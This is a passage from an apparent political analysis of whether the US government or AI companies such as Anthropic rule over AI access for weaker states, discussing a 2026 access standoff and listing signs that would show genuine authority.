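The ruler in such a hierarchy might be a company rather than a state. Segal points out that the leading AI companies could cut a weaker country off from models, data or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Lindsay Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that private firms are already writing the rules of the AI era. A company can also issue new commands of a sort. When Anthropic released Fable, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data for thirty days, and a foreign ministry that wanted the model had to accept this like any other customer.

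The June order is fairly strong evidence against the idea that companies rule. Anthropic had been arranging access for European institutions until one letter from the Commerce Department ended it, and the company's wishes had little effect during those eighteen days.

But the government also needs the companies. Segal reports that Washington spent about $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The government could not easily have built the models it has the power to stop. When it lifted the controls, the terms were largely promises by Anthropic to cooperate, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. Segal considers it an open question whether the firms or the state will govern AI.

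For now, the state appears to be the ruler and the companies its instruments, at least when the two disagree openly. That could change if a company's systems became more capable than anything the government had, or if officials came to depend on the company to understand what they were regulating.

Weaker states have to worry about both the government and the company, because each must keep access to AI open. In the earlier example about trust, a state needed a better than 60 percent chance that its protector would keep its word. If the government and the company each have a 75 percent chance of keeping access open, and their decisions are independent, the chance that both will is about 56 percent. A country could therefore trust each of them enough separately and still be wise to refuse. A treaty with Washington would not cover a change in the company's policy, and a contract with the company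 did not help anyone in June.

### What would mark authority

Authority in AI would have to show itself in conduct that dependence does not explain. Several signs would be observable:

- An ally with a comparable model from another supplier still enforces the leader's limits on dangerous uses against its own companies, at some cost and without close inspection.
- Allies help to punish a country that breaks those limits, when they could safely stay out of it.
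- The leader restricts a model under published rules, hears its allies first, and sometimes reverses its decision because they object.
- A party that opposed the arrangement wins an election in an allied country, could leave without punishment, and keeps the limits anyway.
- Cabinet records show ministers arguing about whether the leader is entitled to make a demand.
- Citizens distinguish between commands. They accept the leader's rules on, say, securing data centers, but reject its instructions about taxes or schools.

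The third sign concerns the leader's restraint, so by itself it would show only that authority was possible. The others would be more persuasive together, since an ally might enforce a limit only because it agreed with it. None of them was clearly present in 2026. The closest was the Commission's complaint, in which it accepted that powerful models need controls but did not say that Washington should decide on them.

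To find out whether a leading state's AI has shaped what people think of that state's right to rule, researchers need to know what people thought before they relied on the AI. AI Frontiers judged in June 2026 that American models were not yet integrated into European public administration. Researchers who want a baseline for Europe would have to survey people while that is still true.
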